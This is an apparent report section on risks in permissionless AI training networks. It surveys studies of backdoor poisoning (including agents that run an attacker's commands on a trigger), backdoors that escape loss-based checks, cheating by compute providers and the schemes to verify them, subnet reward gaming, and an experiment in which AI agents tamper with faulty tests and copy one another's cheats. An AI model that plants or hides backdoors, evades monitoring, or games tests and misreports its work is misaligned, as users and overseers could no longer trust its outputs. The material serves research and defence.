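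Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 text tokens. A miner in the Covenant run processed nearly 12 million in a single round, so a similar amount of poison would be under 4% of that text. This doesn't mean the attack would work there, because Souly and colleagues did not average updates from many miners or compress them, and Covenant-72B is more than five times the size of their largest model. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

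Clean training does not always remove a backdoor, though. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train small models, then trained them as agents on only clean data. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's commands on the user's machine. With one type of trigger, the largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for another type. Larger models were consistently more vulnerable, although the largest had only 4 billion parameters.

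The poisoning hardly affected the models' abilities, which is the most important result for Gauntlet. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. Hu and colleagues concluded that testing a model's abilities on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoor, and Gauntlet's loss score is a test of that kind.

### More ways in

Companies also train on public text that strangers can poison. Shared training adds dangers because strangers handle the updates, the answers or even parts of the model.

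In a design like IOTA's, a miner controls some of the model's layers but never sees the users' text. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) tested whether such a miner could still plant a backdoor. Two of the six researchers work at Gensyn, a shared-training project, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. The team divided a 1-billion-parameter model into four parts and gave an attacker one of the middle ones while training the model to answer finance questions. Afterwards, the trigger cut the share of dangerous requests the model handled safely from 80% to 6%. The loss barely changed. Later safety training helped, but the backdoor still worked on about 60% of requests.

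This attack would probably escape IOTA's proposed test for miners who raise the loss. The random reruns are more likely to catch it, because a tampered part would no longer match the validator's copy. Whether they do depends on when the validator checks and how small a difference it can detect. Ersoy and colleagues did not test their attack against such reruns.

Another kind of shared training uses reinforcement learning. Many machines answer questions with known solutions, and all of them learn from the answers that earn a high reward. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this when the reward depends only on the format and the final result. The attacker gives the right answer but hides something unwanted in the explanation. The answer earns the full reward, so the honest models learn the unwanted part too. When a quarter of the participants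 were malicious, honest models came to include a phrase of the attacker's choice in nearly all their mathematics solutions within about 40 rounds of training.

They also tested two defences. One measures how likely the shared model would be to write each answer, and the other uses a second language model to screen the answers. Together, the defences stopped every attack except one that taught models to write correct but needlessly long solutions, since honest solutions can be long too.

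### Defences that depend on a majority

Honest participants can spread a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied groups that fine-tune a model together by exchanging adapters. One attacker among 16 participants taught its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. Honest participants averaged that adapter into their own and passed it on. In one test, almost nothing seemed wrong for the first twelve rounds, but by the end the worst-affected honest participant's model refused up to 78% of triggered requests.

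Biswas and colleagues propose a defence in which everyone who receives an adapter tests it and compares results with the other recipients. An adapter fails if most recipients find it suspicious or if a second test shows signs of a memorized refusal. Across four combinations of model and data, the defence reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, and wrongly rejected no more than 4.7% of honest adapters.

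That is a strong result, but it covers only backdoors that cause refusals and assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest. Hospitals or banks that know one another can reasonably assume this. In a permissionless network, an attacker can buy more accounts, so whether most neighbours are honest depends on how much it costs to join.

Pluralis Research has become more cautious since 2024, when Long argued that openness would eliminate poisoned models. Two years later he co-wrote *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for detecting sabotage in models whose layers are spread across many machines. The method places trusted checkers between the layers to look for unusual signals. In more than 75 simulated attacks, it was best at catching those that raised the loss most, and it sometimes missed weaker ones. That is a sensible priority for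 keeping a training run going, but Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that decentralized training remains vulnerable to backdoors, which are designed not to affect the loss.

### Safety work on Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B's developers have published no tests that would reveal whether anyone poisoned the model, and none of this research shows that anyone did. Lidin and colleagues describe no safety training, no red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behavior) and no search for backdoors. They fine-tuned the model on about 14.8 billion text tokens of conversation, code, mathematics, science and tasks for agents. Some of those conversations may have included refusals of harmful requests, but the team did not measure whether the chatbot refuses them. All 13 of its published benchmark results concern knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or following instructions.

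They come closest to the subject in a sample conversation. Someone asked the chatbot for four points on the benefits and risks of open-source AI, and it replied that openness can expose vulnerabilities to malicious people.

Covenant AI could have tested for ordinary harmful behavior before release without giving up permissionless training, because it did the fine-tuning itself. Nous Research and Sentient are no stricter than Covenant AI about what their models may say, but they did publish how often their models refuse requests. A backdoor is much harder to test for, since testers would have to guess the trigger.

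Covenant AI published the model's weights, including versions from partway through training, so outsiders can search for backdoors themselves. Miners also uploaded their updates to storage that records the time. If someone kept those files, they could help trace a backdoor to an account, though not necessarily to a person. But someone would have to find the backdoor first, and *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) treats reliable methods for finding backdoors in training data as a future possibility.

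## Checking that computation was done honestly

A miner can get a backdoor past Gauntlet because Gauntlet tests whether an update is useful without checking how the miner produced it. Verified computation is a stricter approach that checks the calculation itself. It provides evidence that a stated model ran on a stated input, or that a stated training program ran on stated data.

Customers have good reason to want computation checked, because they might never notice if a server ran a smaller model than the one they paid for. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a server that charges for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, runs the 13-billion version and keeps the difference.

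Verified computation is no evidence that an answer is good or that a model is safe. If a model invents a court case, a perfect check confirms only that the stated model produced it. A backdoored model also passes, because the backdoor is part of the stated model. In shared training, checking can catch a miner who adds poisoned documents if the network fixes each miner's text and training program exactly, because the added documents will change the result. It won't catch poison that was already in the assigned text.

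### Why honest machines disagree

One way to check a calculation is to run it again and compare the results, but even when both operators are honest, their machines often get slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

A chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

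A graphics chip splits a long sum into parts, works on them at the same time, and combines them in an order that depends on its design. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that many details of how Nvidia's Tensor Cores round and add numbers are unspecified. (Tensor Cores are the parts of a chip that multiply matrices.)

Rounding differences are tiny, but a language model writes one token at a time. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide between them, and everything after that point may differ. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for settling disputes by rerunning models, warns that even one bit of drift makes it hard to tell honest disagreement from dishonesty.

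Designers can force every machine to add numbers in the same order, which makes checks exact but slows the chips. Alternatively, they can accept small differences between results, but then someone could cheat undetected by staying within the allowed margin. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a paper unrelated to Bittensor's token of the same name, takes the second approach and sets a separate error limit for each operation in the model.

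### Random rechecking backed by stake

In Zhang and Wang's protocol, a user sends a request to a randomly chosen server that has put up a stake. With a fixed probability, the protocol then picks a second server and the user sends it the same request. If the answers match, both servers get paid. If they differ, the other servers vote, and a two-thirds majority decides who cheated and should lose their stake. The first server answers before anyone knows whether a check will follow, so it can't choose to be honest only on the requests that get checked.

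Rechecking 5% of requests adds about 5% to the computing bill. The stake has to make up for the other 95%. Suppose cheating saves a server *g* per request, a check comes with probability *p*, and a server that fails loses its stake *S*. Cheating gains (1 − *p*)*g* on average and loses *pS*, so honesty pays better when

*S* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*

| Share of requests checked | Stake must exceed |
|---|---|
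| 50% | the saving |
| 20% | 4 times the saving |
| 5% | 19 times the saving |
| 1% | 99 times the saving |

If an honest answer costs 3 tokens to compute and a smaller model's answer costs 1, cheating saves 2 tokens. A network that checks 5% of requests then needs a stake of more than 38 tokens to make cheating unprofitable on average.

That assumes every check catches a cheat. If checks catch only half of them, checking 5% of answers has the same effect as checking 2.5% perfectly, and the stake must exceed 39 times the saving on one request. One stake may also cover many requests. Even with perfect checks at the 5% rate, a server that cheats 100 times before the first result arrives keeps the savings from 95 unchecked answers on average but loses its stake only once. Deterring it takes a stake of about 96 times the saving on one request. A network could instead withhold payment until the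 checks are complete.

Zhang and Wang also allow for collusion. If a cheat controls a fraction *r* of the servers, the calculation costs *C* and the reward is *R*, their condition is

*p* > *C* / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*))

With a cost of 3, a reward of 10 and a stake of 50, the network must check more than 5% of requests if nobody colludes, and more than 10% if a cheater controls half the servers. The stake can be slightly less than 19 times the cost because a caught cheater also loses a payment larger than the cost. The final vote still depends on most servers being honest.

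Later designs have combined reruns with other safeguards. EigenAI makes reruns match bit for bit and also uses secure hardware. Prime Intellect checks random samples with fingerprints, which takes much less computation than a full rerun.

### Sabotage for an outside reward

The deterrence rule fails when a wrong answer is worth more to someone than the computing it saves. Zhang and Wang's general model includes a term for the most a server could gain by cheating when no one checks its work, but their AI application sets that term equal to the normal reward.

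Suppose a trading firm asks the network to value a company, and a rival would gain 1 million tokens from one wrong answer. A stake of 38 tokens would not deter an attack. If 5% of answers are checked, the stake would have to exceed 19 million tokens, even assuming that a check would stop the attack.

The check would often come too late, because Zhang and Wang let users act on an answer before it is checked, on the grounds that the incentives already make the answer trustworthy. The rival could then collect the million even if the check later exposed the server. If *B* is the outside gain, the stake must now exceed *B*/*p*, or 20 million tokens.

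Honest servers could not afford such stakes for routine work, and the network has no way to determine *B* anyway. A saboteur might even want to be caught, for example after betting that the network's token would fall. Someone trying to stop a dangerous model might also accept losing the stake. Confiscation is therefore a poor defence against determined enemies, though a decent one against lazy servers.

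### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gensyn system in which two or more providers run the same program. Only one of them needs to be honest. If they disagree, a referee finds the first point where their calculations diverged and checks only that point. The customer can act as the referee, using a fairly modest computer.

Suppose two providers each train a model for 8,000 steps and end up with different results:

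1. Each provider sends hashes of 20 saved versions of the model, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differ.
2. The providers rerun those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20.
3. They rerun the 20 disputed steps and send a hash for each one, which identifies the first disputed step.
4. They send hashes for every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation that differs.

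Even then, the referee may not have to calculate anything. If a provider used the wrong operation or input, the referee can see that in the records. The referee redoes the operation only if both providers started from the same input and reported different outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

With 20 versions saved at each stage, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training during a dispute. The saved versions of a model with 8 billion parameters take up a few hundred gigabytes.

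All of this requires honest providers to get identical results. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. It lengthened running times considerably:

| Model and chip | Extra time to answer | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
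| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Having two providers run the 8-billion-parameter model would take about four times the computing of one ordinary run. That is a lot for a chatbot, but Arun and colleagues estimated that cryptographic proofs at the time took at least 10,000 times the computing of the original calculation.

If every provider is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong answer, and if they all submit the same one, there won't be a dispute. Providers that rent machines from the same data centre could also share a fault. In 2025 RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and one graphics chip per provider, so it could not check the large clusters that train leading models. Arun and colleagues also left payment for later work, including how to reward the second provider for work that usually confirms the first.

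Gensyn introduced its Reproducible Execution Environment on 17 March 2026, and Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* dates the launch of its main network to 22 April. The first application was Delphi, a platform where people trade on the outcomes of events and an AI model settles the markets. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, anyone can rerun the model's reasoning and should get the same output on different hardware. This is a sensible use, since traders with money at stake have a reason to check, but it is a far smaller job than checking a long training run carried out by strangers.

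### Fingerprints of a model's activations

Prime Intellect's *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tolerates small rounding differences instead of eliminating them. As a model processes text, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations. TOPLOC compresses the largest activations, which rounding is less likely to disturb, into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens.

A validator runs the stated model over the question and the finished answer, then compares its own activations with the fingerprint. The validator can process the finished text all at once, whereas the worker had to write it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on the model that Prime Intellect trained with public contributors, reports that checking answers is up to 100 times faster than writing them. Validators can reduce the work further by checking only a random sample.

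In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision they tried, and added only 0.26 milliseconds per token. But they acknowledge that it can miss small changes and some uses of 8-bit numbers, which take less computing power.

A more serious gap is that a worker can have a small model write the answer, then run the large model once over the finished text to make the fingerprint. The fingerprint is genuine even though the large model didn't choose the words. Cheating this way saves computing time because the large model can read a text much faster than it can write one, which is also why TOPLOC's checks are fast.

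Two methods from November 2025 address this gap by checking the choice of tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives the worker and the checker the same random seed, which determines nearly every token an honest worker would choose. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

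*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) checks the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. A checker needs to recompute only 10 of them, but the records take 250 to 313 kilobytes per 10,000 tokens, compared with about 81 kilobytes for TOPLOC.

Prime Intellect used its method, TOPLOC, with a large group of contributors in SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data. It split models across machines and extended TOPLOC so that a failed check could be traced to the first faulty worker, who lost the reward. Prime Intellect reports that more than 1,250 graphics chips joined in three days. This is the best evidence that any of these methods works on a public network, though we can't tell from it how many cheats went undetected. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) still classed activation fingerprints as statistical checks that need little computation but give weaker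 guarantees than cryptography.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a server prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private data such as the model's weights. The server first publishes a commitment, a short code that prevents it from swapping the weights later. It then turns the calculation into equations and produces a proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing, so the customer doesn't need a second server or an honest majority.

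The difficulty is the cost of making the proof. The server has to account for every intermediate number, and it works with large whole numbers that AI chips handle badly. Xia and colleagues collected figures from several systems, which ran on different hardware and so allow only a rough comparison:

| System | What it proves | Model size | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |
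| DeepProve | A whole written answer | 270 million | 86 tokens a minute |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Attestable | A model's output | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |

VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training step. Attestable's figure of 53 tokens a second, from a company blog post, is by far the most encouraging. At that speed, a proved answer would arrive faster than most people read, although the test handled one request at a time and commercial servers usually handle many together. If other companies can match it, the extra computation will be a much weaker objection to proving answers, but proving a whole training run would still take a lot of computation.

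Some compromises require less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well the finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses, and leaves the training steps unproven. A proof over 512 tokens took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. *IMMACULATE* (2026) returns to random checking. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and demands proofs only for those.

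Proofs largely avoid the rounding problem because developers first convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. But the proof covers the converted model, which may behave slightly differently from the original. It also covers only what is encoded in the equations, so a customer who doesn't check which model the server committed to could receive a valid proof about the wrong model.

### Secure hardware

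Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it loaded, and the customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's key. Xia and colleagues say this is fast but requires customers to trust both the manufacturer and the design of the sealed area.

Physical tampering with secure hardware is a bigger concern in a permissionless network than in a reputable data centre, because the person with the most to gain from breaking into the chip may have it at home, with plenty of time to work on it. Anyone who extracted a signing key could sign false statements that looked genuine. Secure hardware is probably the most practical choice for ordinary work today, but relying on it alone would be a mistake where one false answer is worth more than the chip.

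### io.net's fake graphics chips

In April 2024 the computing marketplace io.net discovered that people were faking graphics chips (GPUs) to collect rewards. It was preparing to issue a token, and suppliers expected a share for connecting machines. According to a post-mortem by its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, quoted by Chainspot, some people were selling virtual GPUs and other services for faking hardware. In one surge, people tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs.

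The 1.8 million were attempts, so they don't show how many fakes got in. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that the network had recently appeared to have more than 500,000 machines. io.net's tests reduced this to 120,000 "verified" machines, but people had gamed that count too. Shadid finally put the number of real, active GPUs that customers could use in clusters at about 12,000. Attackers had also used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's public explorer.

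Outsiders had noticed that io.net's numbers were inconsistent. Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive, found four different totals, ranging from 7,648 to 564,306. His hand count from the explorer was 11,107, close to the company's eventual figure. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that an io.net executive hinted that Shkreli might have ulterior motives but admitted that the company had made serious mistakes. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, which predates the token's launch, also mentions a "fake worker" incident and reports that the team had found a way to catch the culprits.

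Shadid called the attack a "painful lesson" and apologized. The company blocked devices, patched its software and, CryptoRank reports, began showing connected and verified machines separately. It later required suppliers to stake IO tokens. *$IO Staking* sets a minimum of 200 tokens per card and more for cards that earn more, so a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips needs 16,000. Suppliers who fake hardware can lose some of their stake and have a month to appeal to the company.

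The deterrence rule helps explain both the attack and the remedy. Before the change, someone running a fake GPU had no stake to lose, so even frequent checks could do little more than withhold their rewards. With 200 tokens at risk and a 5% chance of detection, faking a card is unprofitable only if it would earn less than about 10.5 tokens before a check. At a 50% chance, that limit rises to 200 tokens. These figures assume that io.net takes the whole stake, which its rules don't guarantee.

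Super Protocol argued that secure hardware would have prevented the attack. It sells secure computing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a signed statement from a genuine chip would have been harder to fake than the signals io.net accepted. io.net instead introduced an hourly puzzle that tests a machine's speed and memory. A supplier could pass it with a real H100 and still return false results to a customer, because the puzzle doesn't check the customer's job.

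## Whether paying for scores creates uncontrolled optimization pressure

As with io.net's hourly puzzle, every network that pays by formula has some gap between the test and the work. A critic could argue that token payments make the gap dangerous as well as wasteful, because they set thousands of people looking for it and put nobody in charge of what they find. That argument has five premises:

1. Rewards follow a score.
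2. The score is an imperfect measure of what the network wants.
3. Many entrants search for the gaps.
4. What they find shapes the AI systems that the network produces, as well as the payouts.
5. Nobody can correct the problem in time.

The first three predict only that people will game the network, as they game exams and sales targets. Gaming becomes an AI safety problem if the exploits also end up in AI systems that people use and nobody fixes the score first.

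A large number of entrants creates optimization pressure even when nobody cheats. Suppose a contest's score equals an agent's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and all the agents are equally good. On average, a single agent's score is right, but the best score is about 8 points too high among 10 agents, 13 among 100, and 16 among 1,000. A contest that pays only the winner therefore pays partly for luck, and entrants who deliberately look for scoring errors can raise their scores much more than luck would.

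### Agents that memorized the test

ORO runs a Bittensor subnet that pays for AI shopping agents. Miners submit an agent's code, validators run it on invented shopping tasks, and the agent with the highest score earns the emissions. Schilbe reports in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* that within weeks the top agents did no shopping. The tasks were public, so miners had stored the right product for each one in their code. These agents scored above 90% while giving a single word as their reasoning.

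ORO first tried to detect the stored answers by scanning submissions for product codes and comparing them with earlier entries. Miners responded by disguising the codes with a simple cipher or planting words from the tasks in their agents' instructions. ORO publishes its problems and the submitted code, so cheaters could study each new check and work around it.

ORO then changed what it paid for. An agent must now reach a minimum score on the public tasks to enter a daily race on tasks that no miner or validator has seen. Only the race determines who gets paid. The minimum is about nine tenths of the last winner's score, so a win at 55% sets the next minimum at 50%. A separate language model also reads each agent's reasoning and lowers the score if the agent doesn't seem to have compared products or checked prices.

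In the first three races, agents that did well on the public tasks also did well on the new ones, and ORO disqualified some agents that had memorized answers. Three races are a small sample, and ORO has an interest in reporting success, but testing on new tasks addresses the right problem. Every task becomes public once ORO has used it, so ORO has to keep producing new ones, and entrants have to trust whoever produces them not to leak them.

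Schilbe gives no figure for the emissions that went to these agents. The exploit shaped the product, since the winning "shopping agent" was a list of answers. This made it useless but not dangerous, and the first real customer would have noticed that it didn't work.

Ridges, a subnet for software-writing agents, gives the whole reward to the top miner. If the leading agent's code is public, a rival can copy it, improve one line and take the reward from the miner who wrote the rest. Crypto Pilote's *Synthetic data and anti-cheat solutions* describes the subnet's remedy, which requires a miner's code to change by at least 1.5% between versions, or 30 lines in a 2,000-line program. This stops rivals from copying the code and changing only a line or two, but the rule measures how much the code differs, not how much it improves, so a copier can satisfy it by rewriting 30 unimportant lines.

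### Writing for a reward model

Text is harder to grade than shopping because the same text can have many good summaries. Bittensor's early text subnets graded answers partly with reward models, neural networks trained to predict which answer a person would prefer. A miner with a copy of such a model could generate 50 answers to each question and send the one with the highest score.

Some of that search helps the customer, since the reward model is often right. Beyond a certain point, it mostly finds answers that the model overrates, for example because they are long or confident. In 2022 OpenAI researchers measured this by choosing answers with one reward model and rating those answers with a larger, more reliable model. As they searched harder, the first model's ratings kept rising, while the second model's often rose and then fell.

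In such a subnet, customers bear the loss, and the subnet's owner has to fix the problem by rewriting the validators' code. According to Crypto Pilote, subnets now have validators slip in questions with known answers, send different miners different questions, reward unusual answers, and check for suspiciously fast replies. These methods work well against copying and laziness, but less well against a miner who answers every question honestly but in the style that the reward model overrates.

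In text subnets, the AI model itself can also learn the exploit. Validators send invented questions when no customers are asking any, and miners use the resulting scores to improve their models. Retraining on those scores teaches a model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and it keeps doing so when it answers real customers. This comes much closer to supporting the argument than a shopping agent with stored answers does, though the model may have learned nothing worse than padding its answers.

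### Paying people to hold a token

The boldest case is subnet 28, where the owner seems to have written the exploit into the scoring rule. According to *dTAO mechanism out of control?* (tzedonn, 2025), an anonymous user took over the subnet just before Dynamic TAO began in February 2025 and renamed it "TAO Accumulation Corporation". Validators scored miners by their holdings of the subnet's own token, and miners did not have to run any code.

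Emissions then followed token prices, so buying the token raised the subnet's income. That income went to the largest holders, which gave people a reason to buy more. tzedonn called this a Ponzi scheme and reports that the subnet became the seventh largest by market value.

The Opentensor Foundation ended it by using its own large stake to run custom validator code that pushed holders to sell. The token lost 98% of its value within hours, and those who still held it bore the loss.

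Someone has since deleted the subnet's GitHub page, so the scoring details depend on tzedonn's account. The foundation's intervention has slightly better support, because Own Your Mind's *Bittensor*, a TAO holder's review, also describes it and gives the same 98% fall. TAO Times' *Jason Calacanis Backed Bittensor Fund* lists another 2025 subnet with a similar idea, Rich Kids of TAO, which offered "wealth-based rewards".

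The foundation could act quickly because the new system was about a week old and stake in the network's general pool still directed about 95% of emissions. tzedonn expected that share to fall to around 20% within a year and doubted that anyone could repeat the rescue.

A similar problem returned in 2026, when emissions depended on the flow of money into each subnet. TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters* reports that Bittensor's founder, Jacob Steeves, accused the owner of subnet 104 of repeatedly buying small amounts of the subnet's own token to attract emissions. Steeves announced that from 26 May the network would block emissions to subnets that did this. It would also block emissions to subnets whose owners had abandoned them, subnets that paid only their owners' accounts, and subnets that had long paid no miners and had no plan to start.

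Travis Millott, a Bittensor supporter who posts as Tao Templar, thought the list missed a bigger gap. Newly registered subnets were collecting nearly the maximum support from one part of the formula before they had produced anything. He also argued that leaving abuse visible pressures developers to fix the formula, and that blocking abusers one at a time relieves that pressure. The network changed the formula the following month, about seven months after introducing it.

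The two subnets show that a network can spend its budget on nothing for a while, and that someone with enough power can stop the spending. They are not evidence that bad incentives produce bad AI, because neither exploit involved any AI.

### Numerai's stakes

Numerai, a hedge fund that buys stock-market forecasts from outsiders, designed its payments to deter one kind of gaming. Its 2017 white paper presented the fund's token as a way to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in past data that will not recur. Someone who tests 1,000 worthless models on old prices will find one that looks excellent by luck, just as the best of 1,000 equal agents scores 16 points too high.

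In a contest with free entry and a prize for the best record, each additional worthless model gives the entrant another chance to win by luck. Numerai's payments and penalties are instead roughly proportional to the entrant's stake multiplied by the forecast's score on later prices. If a worthless forecast scores zero on average, 1,000 of them earn nothing on average, however good they looked on old data. Staking also makes use of the entrant's private knowledge of how many models they tried, since someone who kept the best of 1,000 attempts has good reason to bet very little on it.

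A smaller problem with Numerai's design was that a forecast could score well by resembling everyone else's, and the fund would then be paying for something it already had. Numerai later began to reward forecasts for what they added to the other entrants' combined forecast.

Numerai's entrants search for high scores as hard as any miner, but their search is mostly useful because they can't look up next month's prices, and those who overfit bear the loss themselves. This is good evidence that paying strangers for scores doesn't have to produce bad results. It isn't evidence about networks without an owner, because Numerai alone chooses the data, the target and the payment rule, and can change them when it finds a loophole.

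### Burning a subnet's rewards

Bittensor's validators can informally punish a whole subnet by giving all their points to an account that belongs to the subnet's owner instead of scoring its miners. The chain withholds that account's rewards and, by default, destroys the tokens. Validators call this burning. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, an unofficial document from March 2026, describes burning as the network's main way of enforcing its norms.

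A burn can quickly punish a fraudulent subnet, but it would work equally well against an innocent one, because the scoring formula enforces any burn joined by validators with more than half the stake. Suppose validators with 60% of the stake burn and the other 40% go on scoring miners honestly. The majority now gives every miner a zero, so the chain clips the honest validators' scores to zero as well, and once their old bonds have faded they earn nothing. If only 40% burn, the burners earn nothing instead. Each validator therefore does best by joining the side it expects most of the stake to take, which is also why weight copying is attractive.

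A burn also takes pay from every miner on the subnet, including those who did good work for a dishonest owner. To limit this harm, the draft code says that, except in emergencies, validators should warn the owner first, publish their evidence, declare conflicts of interest, and treat friends and strangers alike. These norms are sensible, but they depend entirely on validators choosing to follow them and delegators choosing to leave validators who don't.

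The penalty has since become harsher because the emission formula now gives less to subnets that withhold miners' pay. A subnet that burns all of that pay receives no new TAO, according to Learn Bittensor's *Miner Burn*.

Subnet owners also burn rewards for their own reasons, and outsiders can find it hard to tell what those reasons are. In 2025 TAO Times' *Spotting Subnet Scams* described a dashboard that flagged 32 subnets for burning all their miners' rewards, and treated the active ones as "guilty until proven innocent". FalconX's *State of Bittensor* reports that 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% by 16 April 2026. Some may have had no work worth paying for, while others wanted to limit their token's supply. TAO Daily cites Bitcast as a subnet that burned heavily but had real revenue to offset its emissions.

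The code forbids subnets from enabling malware, botnets and sexual images of children, so validators could in principle burn a subnet for producing harmful AI. Bittensor expects validators to police subnets because they hold a lot of tokens, and scams lower the tokens' value. They would have less financial motive to act against harmful AI, because a popular subnet that sold a dangerous service might raise that value.

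### An AI as the referee

ORO's reasoning judge and the text subnets' reward models are both AI models that determine who gets paid. Vitalik Buterin warned about this arrangement in a January 2024 essay. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) lists the roles he considered for AI: taking part in a crypto system, helping people use one, serving as its rules, or being what the system is built to create. He was most cautious about using AI as the rules.

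If the model is open, an attacker can download it, privately try millions of inputs without penalty, and submit the one that works. If it is closed, outsiders cannot check it, and participants have to trust its operator as they would trust a company.

Cryptographic proofs offer a partial solution, since an operator could keep the judge secret and still prove that the same judge scored every entry, though not that the judge was fair. Blockworks' *It’s Vitalik’s birthday today — and he’s optimistic on crypto-AI integrations* reports that Buterin thought such methods could multiply the computing required by 200, and that he suggested hiding both the model and its training data from attackers. Proofs require less computing now than they did then.

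Entrants also learn a little about what a hidden judge rewards from every score they receive. A Bittensor subnet with the default settings completes 20 scoring rounds a day, so a miner can collect 7,300 scores in a year from one account, or 73,000 from ten. Buterin's warning therefore applies especially to subnets, where the same people compete for money before the same judge every day.

Buterin repeated the warning in 2025, when software developers were discussing whether AI could run crypto projects. According to ForkLog, he predicted that people would attack any AI that allocated funding by sending it some version of "give me all the money". He preferred an open market in which many models compete to make the decisions and a human jury evaluates them. An attack that fools one model may not fool the others, and attackers can't rehearse against a human jury as they can against a model they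 have downloaded. But people judge slowly, so a jury could check only a small sample of a busy subnet's answers.

### A person who cheats and a model that cheats

Most of these cases involve a person gaming a payout. The miner who stored ORO's answers understood the rules and deliberately wrote code to cheat. If ORO had stopped paying for public tasks, that miner would have stopped storing their answers. The cheating did not change any language model inside the agent.

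Weight copying, model hoarding and fake graphics chips cost a network money without teaching any model to cheat. A model that learns to cheat during training is a different problem because it may keep cheating after the payments change, even on tasks that nobody scores.

An exploit that raises a miner's payout can become part of a model's behavior in two main ways. A miner or a network can train a model on the scores, as miners on text subnets do. Or the miner can be an AI agent that looks for exploits without any person deciding to cheat, which has become realistic because agents can now write and submit code with little supervision.

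### Cheating that spread among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents behave when they can see one another's work. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, each a separate model session. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish, and forbade them from tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. Doing either to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

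Among agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams did after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

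Once the record held a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record for three of OpenAI's models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

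Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test instead.

Vaid found evidence that a cheat in the record can spread both because it shows that the team tolerates cheating and because it shows how to cheat. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted, which suggests that they took acceptance as permission. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, probably because it was the only code they could see that passed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat copied it anyway.

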